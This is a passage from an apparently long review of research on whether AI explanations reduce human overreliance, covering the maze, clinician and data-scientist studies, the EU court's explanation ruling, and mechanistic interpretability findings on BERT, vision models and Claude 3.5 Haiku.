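Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is more like a choice than a fixed weakness of human thinking. A person can accept the AI's advice, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the problem by solving it alone or checking the advice. People weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each strategy, often without being aware of it, and use the one that seems most worthwhile.

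A simple calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its advice is worth 8 points on average. If she can always solve the problem herself, but the effort is equivalent to losing 5 points, doing so is worth only 5, and she will accept the advice. An explanation that lets her find the right answer with 4 points of effort won't change her choice, because checking is then worth 6. If checking takes 1 point of effort, it is worth 9, and she will check. She doesn't need the explanation for an easy problem that she can solve alone with 1 point of effort. If a right answer is worth 40 points, accepting is worth 32 and solving the hard problem herself is worth 35, so she will solve it even without an explanation.

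According to this theory, many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an argument about an LSAT question, for example, isn't much easier than answering the question.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

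| What the researchers compared | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Coloured line or no explanation, small mazes (10 × 10) | No notable difference |
| Coloured line or no explanation, medium mazes (25 × 25) | No notable difference |
| Coloured line or no explanation, large mazes (50 × 50) | Lower with the line |
| Written directions ("left, up, right…") or coloured line, medium and large mazes | Higher with written directions |
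| Line that turned blue after going through a wall, large mazes | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze, large mazes | Lower with the larger bonus |

The written directions described the same path as the coloured line, but people had to trace them through the maze word by word. They did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. In the last experiment, the researchers estimated how much money an explanation was worth to people. It was worth more when it was easy to follow and when the maze was hard.

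These results mostly fit the theory, but the researchers also expected the coloured line to help in medium mazes, and it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be. The figure of zero for the blue line comes from only 15 people.

The bigger question is how many explanations let people check an answer as easily as a line through a maze does. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, and anyone can see this without knowing how the AI found it. A loan officer can confirm that the contributions in Marta's SHAP table add up to her score, but that doesn't show whether Marta would repay the loan.

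An attribution can sometimes help people spot a bad decision. For the part-time worker with forty years at the same firm, the table would show −80 for income, −30 for debt and +140 for years in the job. An officer who knows something about lending might well ask why forty years of part-time work should outweigh everything else, but she would need both that knowledge and the idea to ask. Participants in the apartment experiments could likewise have questioned a weight of $350,000 per bathroom, but those who saw it were often worse at correcting the price than those who did not.

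The maze experiments were also designed so that every wrong answer came with a visibly faulty explanation. A real model can give a reasonable-looking explanation for a wrong answer, for instance because it lacks a fact that the person also lacks. Making that explanation easier to read won't help the person catch the mistake.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Making it harder to accept advice without thinking can also reduce overreliance. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three such measures on people using an AI.

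One experiment used data from 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. They made both choices from lists of about ten items. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour as explanations. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient.

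Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a statement of its confidence. The forcing designs delayed the suggestion and explanation. In one, people made their own decision first and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

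| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions, and they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Performance across all the questions did not improve significantly. The percentages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy was about 72% if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, so the effects largely cancelled out. Forcing therefore makes most sense where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

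The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. In the third apartment experiment, people also gave their own estimates first, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model. That supports deciding first, but the apartment experiments differed in other ways too.

In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided before they saw the AI's advice. If deciding first makes people more careful, those experiments will underestimate overreliance in ordinary software, where the advice usually appears straight away.

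Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than getting the advice right away. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, but those differences could have been due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing helped some people more than others, using a short questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But both groups improved by similar amounts at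 choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the gap appeared mainly in the harder, two-part answer. Vasconcelos's team found no link between need for cognition and the benefit of explanations in the large mazes.

### Experiments with clinicians

Most of these participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Clinicians have expert knowledge and are used to weighing advice, which helps, but they also miss mistakes. *Do as AI say* (2021) reports that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, and that those with less experience of the task were especially inclined to agree with it. It made no difference whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or from a person, which matches what Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team found with their "human expert" label.

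Explanations also seem to help some clinicians more than others. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine with 106 radiologists. Correct advice with explanations helped the non-radiologists, but the radiologists were already accurate on most of the cases, so advice had little room to improve their results. The analysis covered only six cases per doctor, and the doctors knew that no real patient would be affected. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) described research led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on several kinds of explanation for diagnosing skin diseases, where both the benefits and the risks also depended on the user's expertise.

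A brain-scan trial suggests that ignoring good AI advice may hurt clinicians' performance more than following bad advice. Yesil (2026) summarises the trial, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including trainees and doctors from other fields, each looked for bleeding in 50 CT scans of the head. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, apparently a preprint on the same trial, adds that participants came from ten countries and some thought aloud or had their eye movements recorded.

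When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as when clinicians read the scans unaided. A clinician who gets 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right with such advice. Participants also found annotated predictions more useful than plain ones. An annotation on a scan resembles the coloured line in a maze more than a SHAP table does, because it shows the clinician where to check for blood herself.

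But this comparison doesn't show how much the annotations contributed. Clinicians who saw them also received a correct answer, which helps even without an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of a model's predictions and explanations separately by having ten sonographers estimate the age of a fetus from images in three stages. The predictions alone reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. If the study had compared only unaided sonographers with those who had both predictions and explanations, this improvement would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

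Yesil reports that in the brain-scan trial, rejecting right advice reduced clinicians' performance more than accepting wrong advice did. This may be partly because 80% of the advice was right, which gave clinicians four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. The loan officer faced the same proportions. Without explanations, she rejected right advice 12 times and accepted wrong advice 10 times, although she was much less likely to make a mistake when the advice was right. With explanations, she rejected right advice 4 times and accepted wrong advice 15 times. Which mistake reduces performance more therefore depends on the AI's accuracy as well as people's habits, so a hospital can't assume that the trial's result will hold for a different system.

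With correct annotated advice, clinicians took about 1.8 seconds less per scan than without AI, a difference that could have been due to chance. Yesil attributes the lack of a significant speedup to the effort of checking what the annotations marked. The clinicians did this checking in a controlled study, without the interruptions and tiredness of an emergency department. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, interrupted or tired clinicians would check less often.

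## Studies of the specialists who build models and explain them to others

The clinicians in these experiments worked with explanations that someone else had prepared. A data scientist usually does this work, and knows far more about models than a doctor or a loan officer does. Studies of these specialists at work give reasons to doubt that they reliably find a model's faults or tell other people about them. If they did both, it would matter less that most recipients can't check a model.

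### Faults that data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists would notice problems hidden in a task. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what tends to go wrong in their daily work. The researchers then built six such problems into a task based on 1994 US census records, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

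Eleven data scientists explored the records and the model. Six worked with a generalized additive model, which has one curve per feature, and five used SHAP with a more complex model. Both tools came with charts showing which features mattered most overall, how a single feature affected the predictions, and how much each feature contributed to one prediction. The participants then answered ten questions, six of which concerned the problems. Kaur and colleagues marked the answers generously, counting a problem as found if someone expressed any confusion or suspicion about it or asked for more tests.

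| Problem | What there was to notice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The model had learned from 1994 records and might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Twenty wrong predictions can't show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | A tenth of the high earners had the same age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education appeared twice, once in words and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
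| Arbitrary groups | Weekly working hours came in wide bands, such as 30 to 60 | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate groups | 1 of 11 |

The questions gave strong hints about the first two problems. One asked whether the model would work well on current data, and the other asked for suggested improvements based on 20 wrong predictions. To find the other four problems, participants had to notice something odd in a chart, and they did so 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

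The badly filled gaps show how a faithful explanation can fail. Real records often lack some values, and a common repair is to fill each gap with the average. The researchers imitated a bad repair of this kind by changing the age of some high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This made being exactly 38 a sign of a high income. The model learned this pattern, and the charts correctly showed a spike at 38. One participant didn't know the reason for the spike but decided that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. Another ran a statistical test on the records, got a result that agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same faulty records, so it didn't help. To find the problem, the participant would have had to ask why so many well-paid people were the same age.

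Some participants trusted the tools because other people use them. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but reasoned that such a popular tool must show them for a good reason. Two others lost patience and made little use of the tools. One of them had noticed that the charts used different scales. Many other participants missed this and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Participants saw the same kinds of chart, could consult a tutorial, and described what the axes meant. One axis of each chart shows a score, such as a SHAP contribution.

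| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the label | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

People who answered incorrectly often mistook the scores for the model's predictions, as if the −20 beside income in Marta's table were her credit score. This question may make people look less competent than they are, because someone can see which bar is longest without being able to define its units. But a data scientist who has to explain the chart to a customer will need the definition.

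For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in two of the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were neither significantly more likely to mention a suspicion nor significantly less willing to put the model into use. About two-thirds of all survey participants leaned towards using it. Some came up with explanations for the rearranged charts, and one found it sensible that being married and white indicated a high income.

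People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and to be more reluctant to put the model into use. But one person with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience looked at the rearranged charts and saw no warning signs.

### Why ready-made charts may make people less careful

Four years later, Kaur and a different team suggested that these results occurred because practitioners satisfice, meaning that they stop at the first answer that seems good enough (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*).

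Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger with a family of three and a fare of $52.55 survived. A data scientist has to say which change would reverse this prediction: a family of five, a fare of $10, or an age of 70. Each seems possible, because a larger family is harder to get to the lifeboats, a cheap fare suggests a cabin on the lower decks, and older passengers were less likely to survive.

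The first two changes would reverse the prediction, but the third wouldn't, because age makes less difference to a passenger in first class. The chart for age doesn't make this interaction between age and class obvious. A data scientist who stops at the first convincing reason may correctly choose the fare or wrongly choose the age. Both reasons sound equally good, so he can't tell whether his answer is right.

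To test the idea, the researchers registered their hypotheses and randomly divided 119 practitioners into five groups. All worked with the census data in an online notebook, a document that combines text, code and results. The control group had a model and the usual code but no ready-made explanations. Two groups had static charts, one showing the curves of a generalized additive model and the other showing SHAP results. The other two had interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google that let people, for example, change one person's details and see the new prediction. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as why the model had got a particular case wrong, and could open a hint for each.

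| | Control | Curves | SHAP charts | Microsoft dashboard | Google dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Minutes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

People with static charts took between a fifth and a quarter of the control group's time. They were also 17 percentage points less accurate, which Kaur and colleagues report as 17%. The control group got about three of the five questions right, and people with static charts got about two. People who used the dashboards spent no longer than those with static charts, were no more accurate, and found the work more tiring. The researchers had expected the dashboards to make people spend longer and think harder.

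The researchers conclude that both kinds of tool led people to settle for plausible answers, but for different reasons. The static charts were so easy to read that people saw no need to look further, and some said the charts agreed with common sense. The dashboards were so tiring that people fell back on what they already believed. The control group had to read documentation and write code, which kept them involved without wearing them out.

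Guessing could explain much of this data. The researchers counted two of the five answers to each question as correct, so someone who picked at random would score 40% on average. The four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. The researchers also took plausible answers as a sign of satisficing, but three of the five options were plausible, so random choices would be plausible 60% of the time. The groups with tools chose plausible answers 280 times out of 470, which is also about 60%. These totals can't show whether people were satisficing or guessing. Their mistakes are better evidence. People with static charts who chose a plausible but wrong answer mostly chose the one that a quick look at the chart would suggest, and guessing wouldn't favour that answer.

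Another possibility is that people couldn't read the charts, as the 2020 survey suggests. In that case, spending more time on them would not have helped much. A bonus for correct answers would help separate the two explanations. If practitioners satisfice, a bonus should improve their answers about a model, just as people relied less on wrong advice when Vasconcelos and colleagues offered them more money for solving mazes. If they don't understand the charts, it should make little difference. The practitioners in this experiment all received the same $25 gift card, whatever their score. The researchers accept that a different payment might change the results, though they think it would have to be large for people with full-time jobs.

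The experiment compared explanations that were already on the screen with explanations that took some work to get, so the control group's success does not show that practitioners are better off without explanations. Members of the control group opened twice as many hints as the people with static charts, and some hints led to explanations of the same kind. For one question, the hint contained the same chart that the other groups saw straight away. A small obstacle also made people more careful in a similar experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where people had to wait for an AI's advice or click to see it.

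The two studies by Kaur's teams found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In 2020, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately. In 2024, the more accurate people were less confident in their answers and more likely to think that the data contained errors. The difference may be due to the questions. Many of the 2020 questions required people to find something on a chart, such as the third most important feature, and people can usually tell whether they have found it. In 2024, people had to work out why the model behaved as it did, and it is harder to judge whether such an answer is right. The 2024 figures also combine all five groups. The control group was both more accurate and less confident than the others, so differences between the groups could produce this pattern even if doubt made no individual more accurate.

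Experience also helped less in 2024. People with more of it were as likely as others to settle for a plausible answer, though they were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a quick look at the chart suggested. One participant said they had seen similar datasets before and could guess which features would matter. This knowledge saves time when a new model behaves like the old ones, but makes it harder to notice when the model has learned something strange.

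### Experts and novices with the same charts

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied what experience changes by having 12 experts and 11 novices in data science think aloud while using SHAP on the Titanic data. They sorted participants by their scores on an AI literacy test and checked the grouping in interviews. The experts were more skilled than the novices, but all the participants were between 21 and 30, so none had decades of practice.

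The novices relied on the charts for guidance. They moved quickly from the data to SHAP, studied each chart closely, and asked what the colours and axes meant. One saw that passengers with expensive tickets had survived more often and supposed that their part of the ship had more lifeboats. The experts began by considering the purpose of the data and formed their own hypotheses. They typically studied one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest, and used SHAP to check their hypotheses, though several wrote their own code instead.

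After this, everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, a difference of less than one question. Scores varied so much within each group that the gap could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to how people worked rather than to their ability. The novices had inspected every chart and remembered more of its contents, while the experts had skimmed. One novice also described going back to the charts to confirm each answer.

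A high score on such a quiz shows that someone can find and use what is in the charts, but not that they would notice a fault in the model. A novice who treats SHAP as the truth will do well as long as the charts contain nothing misleading. In the 2020 study, someone with the same habit would have reported the spike at 38 correctly and seen nothing wrong with it.

The experts were more suspicious, but not always of the right thing. One didn't know whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, like a weight in the bank's formula. It is a contribution, like Marta's −15 for debt, rather than a weight, like debt's −3. When the charts suggested the model had learned from a few unusual passengers, several experts distrusted SHAP as a result. Only two recognised that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. The same mistake at Marta's bank would be to see +140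 for the part-time worker's forty years in the job and blame the table, when the fault is in the bank's formula.

Both groups scored far higher than the people with SHAP charts in the 2024 experiment. The questions were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the working conditions probably mattered too. Participants here spent about 20 minutes on the SHAP charts, while those in the 2024 experiment spent less than five on the whole set of questions. A researcher also kept asking participants here to say what they were thinking. Some novices who misread the more complicated charts at first became more accurate as the session went on, which suggests that practitioners can learn to read them.

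Naqvi's team also had trouble finding genuine participants. Their first call for volunteers, on Reddit and LinkedIn, brought 400 people with high scores on the literacy test. Interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores suggested, and that they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers started again, recruiting through newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. Both of Kaur's teams had also recruited partly through social media and relied on people's own ratings of their experience. Some of their "practitioners" may therefore have known little about machine learning, which would make specialists look worse than they are. That problem would not explain why the control group did better in 2024, because random assignment should have spread such people across all five groups.

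### What computer scientists think doctors want

A specialist who interprets a model correctly still has to choose what to tell other people about it. *What is Interpretable?* (Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar, 2018) tested whether specialists can predict what will persuade doctors. The researchers trained a neural network on the records of about 30,000 patients with heart failure to estimate each patient's risk of dying within a year. Fourteen doctors saw different combinations of information about the network and rated their confidence in it. Thirty computer scientists saw the same material and predicted how confident an average doctor would be in the network.

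The material described the patient data, how the researchers had trained the network, and how accurate it was. It also included two kinds of simplified model that imitated the network, one made of weights and the other of decision trees. The computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident if they saw everything except the description of the training, but four other combinations scored higher with the doctors. The combination that included everything scored lower than some shorter ones.

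The two groups also disagreed about individual items. Doctors found the weights the least useful, but the computer scientists had expected them to do about as well as the trees. Doctors rated the description of the training almost as useful as the details of the data, but the computer scientists had rated it low. When doctors looked at individual patients, their confidence rose most if they could change a patient's details and see how the risk changed, and learning whether the patient had survived added little; the computer scientists had predicted the reverse.

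The curse of knowledge would lead specialists to assume that doctors know more than they do. That may be why they overrated the weights, which look simple to anyone who works with them. But they seem to have underrated the training, perhaps because they thought it too technical for doctors. Doctors are used to asking how researchers ran a clinical trial, and they may have wanted to know how the network was trained. If so, simplifying everything wouldn't help, because specialists don't know which parts their listeners will find hard.

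This evidence is weak, however. Fourteen doctors are very few for so many combinations, and Lahav and colleagues write that they need more participants for statistically significant results. They also measured confidence, not understanding. They regard confidence as part of what makes a model interpretable, because doctors won't use a model they don't trust. But in Eiband's small experiment, even empty explanations made people feel that they understood an app. The computer scientists misjudged what would make doctors confident, but nobody tested whether they also misjudged what would help doctors recognise the network's mistakes.

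### Explaining the algorithm instead of the decision

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes what happens when specialists have to explain a model to colleagues. Passi worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American company that owns many smaller businesses. He and Jackson collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. They changed the names of the company and its staff.

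In one project, the data scientists built a model to help a business sell information about people who wanted car loans but had poor credit. Lenders usually turned down anyone with a credit score below 500, but the business knew the scores of only some applicants, and only as ranges. Max, a data scientist, trained a neural network to predict who was above 500. He removed people in the 476 to 525 range from the data because nobody could tell which side of 500 they were on. The network was then right 76% of the time, but only for people whose scores were not close to 500.

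Max presented the result to the business staff with a description of the technique. One manager said later that they "got no explanation of how things worked" and that the formulas soon became overwhelming. Max thought it wasn't very important to know how the network reached its decisions, and compared the network to a child who learns to answer "hi" without anyone asking why. Martin, the director of data science, said he could tell people which algorithm the team had used, how they had tested it, and its strengths and weaknesses, but not why one customer had scored 0.9 and another 0.84.

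The business staff wanted to know exactly that. Passi and Jackson distinguish an explanation of how an algorithm works in principle from an explanation of why a model makes a specific decision. The first kind would tell Marta that her bank uses a weighted sum, chose the weights to fit past loans, and tested them on other loans, but not why it had turned her down. Martin reasonably suggested a trial run, which could show the staff whether the network worked even if they didn't understand it. They didn't trust the network enough to agree.

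Max's difficulty was partly that he could not explain individual decisions. A data scientist today could run SHAP on the network and produce a chart for each customer's decision. But in the 2020 survey, only about one in eighteen respondents, all of whom worked with machine learning, could accurately describe the scores on such a chart, so the data scientist would still need to explain what the chart meant.

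The company's other project shows that people can also accept an explanation too easily. The model predicted which customers of a marketing business would cancel their subscriptions. Only about 30% of the customers picked out by the better version did so. Parth, a business analyst, said in a later interview that he had been disappointed because he had expected 80% or 90%. The data scientists argued that human behaviour is hard to predict and that the list was still better than nothing. They could have been right. If 3% of customers normally cancel, a list on which 30% do is ten times better than calling customers at random. But a number like 30% is hard to judge without knowing what to compare it with. Higher numbers cause confusion too. The project manager complained that when his team reported 90% accuracy, business staff thought each customer on the list was 90% certain to leave.

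At the meeting where the data scientists presented the results, the analysts focused on a list of the model's most important features, such as how much a customer used the service. They hardly discussed the model's accuracy and didn't look at any customer's account. Within minutes, they called the results useful because the list matched what they already believed. When Parth asked why a feature he considered important was missing from the top ten, the project manager suggested that the business already focused on it so much that it no longer made a difference. This is possible, but it means the list couldn't give them a reason to doubt the model, because they took familiar features near the top as confirmation and had an explanation for one that ranked lower.

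Passi and Jackson's evidence comes from one company, where the researcher was also a member of the data science team. Business staff were sometimes reluctant to criticise the team in front of him, so they may have been more dissatisfied than they admitted. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, in fields that included banking, health care and transport. Some of the interviewees' models supported decisions on which lives depended.

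Hong and colleagues distinguish three roles: the people who build a model, the "breakers" who look for its faults, and the people who use it. According to the interviewees, people in these roles come to understand the model by comparing their ideas of how it works. They do this while planning and building the model and after putting it into use. Explanations help colleagues trust one another as well as the model. The loan project had some of this exchange, since the business analysts supplied the threshold of 500 and Max went back to work on his network after hearing the staff's objections. But the manager felt that the presentation only let the staff say whether they liked the numbers, not evaluate the model.

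Most of the interviewees were data scientists or engineers, so this is mainly the explainers' view. Still, it suggests that colleagues have an advantage over customers. An analyst who doesn't follow an explanation can ask another question, which shows the data scientist what was unclear. Explainers don't get this feedback when they use a chart or a letter.

### What a company has to tell the person affected

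Someone in Marta's position usually gets only a letter, and European Union law sets some requirements for what it must contain. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely automatically. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in case C-203/22.

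The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. She asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough. When she tried to have that decision enforced, another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice exactly what the agency had to tell her.

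The Court held that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so that she can tell which of her data the company used and how. The Court found that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It based this on the purpose of the right. A person is entitled to give her point of view and challenge an automated decision, and she can't do that properly if she doesn't understand how the company reached it.

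The two rejected forms fail for slightly different reasons. Someone without mathematical training can't use a complex formula, even a short one, and Max's presentation had this problem. A list of every step might consist of simple sentences, but the same person would have to work through all of them and still find out for herself which ones decided her case. Martin's description of the algorithm and its testing was neither a formula nor a list of steps, but it would also fall short because it did not explain how the network had used any particular customer's data.

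The word "actually" also rules out a letter that gives a believable reason the company didn't use, such as missed payments in Marta's case. The Court therefore asks for an explanation that is both faithful and short. It added that a complicated procedure doesn't excuse a company from giving one. If the company thinks the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to the authority or court in charge, which then decides how much the person may see.

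The Court suggested that one way to meet the standard is to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Marta's bank could write that she would have received the loan if she had owed 14 instead of 15. A company can produce such a sentence for a neural network by changing the inputs and running the network again, even if researchers don't yet understand what happens inside it.

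The sentence would be short and true, and it would give Marta something to check, because she knows what she owes. But it wouldn't mention her years in the job, so she could still make the mistake of changing jobs. The judgment also doesn't require the bank to find out whether she understood the letter, and nearly half of the people in Xuan's experiment misjudged what a counterfactual explanation contained.

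## What researchers report when they try to understand large neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between the input and the output. They are better equipped to explain a network than anyone else, because they can read every weight, repeat any calculation, and change it partway through to see the effect. If even they can't find a short and accurate account of a network, clearer charts and letters won't solve the problem.

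### Directions and circuits

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units, or neurons. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for weighted combinations of neurons, called directions, that each stand for one concept.

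Suppose Marta's bank used a network with a layer of two neurons, and heavy debt corresponded to the direction 0.6 × first neuron + 0.8 × second neuron. An applicant whose data produced activity of 3 and 1 in the two neurons would score 2.6 for heavy debt, and one whose data produced 1 and 3 would score 3.0. Someone who thought the first neuron alone stood for debt would rank the two applicants in the wrong order.

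Researchers usually call these internal concepts "features", although they are not inputs like income or debt. A circuit is a group of features that raise or lower one another's activity as the network produces an output.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the data

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron or a direction stands for by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe how this can mislead, because the common pattern can change with the dataset. BERT is a language model from Google with 768 neurons in its final layer. When the researchers used questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song meant. With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described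 an event, such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

Anyone using only one of these collections would have had a convincing label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it. This had happened to the researchers themselves, whose pilot work with a single collection suggested clear meanings for many neurons.

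The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random selections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random selections. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for directions chosen at random. We have no reason to expect a random direction to stand for anything, so a clear pattern among the top examples is poor evidence that the model uses that concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

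Part of the reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. In the same way, the ten northernmost residents of one country might all be fishermen and those of another might all herd reindeer, even though north has nothing to do with the meaning of either job. Some of BERT's patterns were more consistent. In about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed this pattern in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

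Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using text from many sources. It also argues that neurons that predict a particular next word are less prone to the illusion, but notes that it could still occur.

### Whether larger networks are easier to understand

People can also test their idea of what a neuron does by predicting its response to new inputs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had online workers do this for 767 units from nine networks that classify images. For each unit, workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either photographs or synthetic images generated for that unit. The workers then chose which of two new photographs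 activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, even though the networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. One might expect larger networks to do better, because a network with more units has less need to use each one for several concepts, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's. Two of the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. For every network, synthetic pictures helped less than photographs did.

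Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs were the most and least activating in the collection. The researchers repeated the experiment for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activity. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit at its extremes, but not much about how it behaves the rest of the time. The feed-ranking experiment by Popowski's team had the same weakness.

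Zimmermann and colleagues tested single units, so directions might still be easier to understand. Their networks were also far smaller than today's language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku shared internal concepts across languages more than a smaller model did. A larger model might therefore give people fewer separate concepts to learn, but nobody tested whether people found the larger model easier to understand.

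### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Haiku with a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Because a single neuron in Haiku can respond to several concepts, the researchers trained an easier-to-interpret replacement for part of the network. It has 30 million units, of which only a tiny share are active at once, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, a program calculates how strongly the active concepts affect one another and draws the result as a graph. The researchers label the concepts, group similar ones, and look for the main paths through the graph.

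Haiku completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin", an answer it might have memorised or derived in two steps. In the graph, concepts related to Dallas activated concepts related to Texas, which combined with the concept of a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used both routes at the same time.

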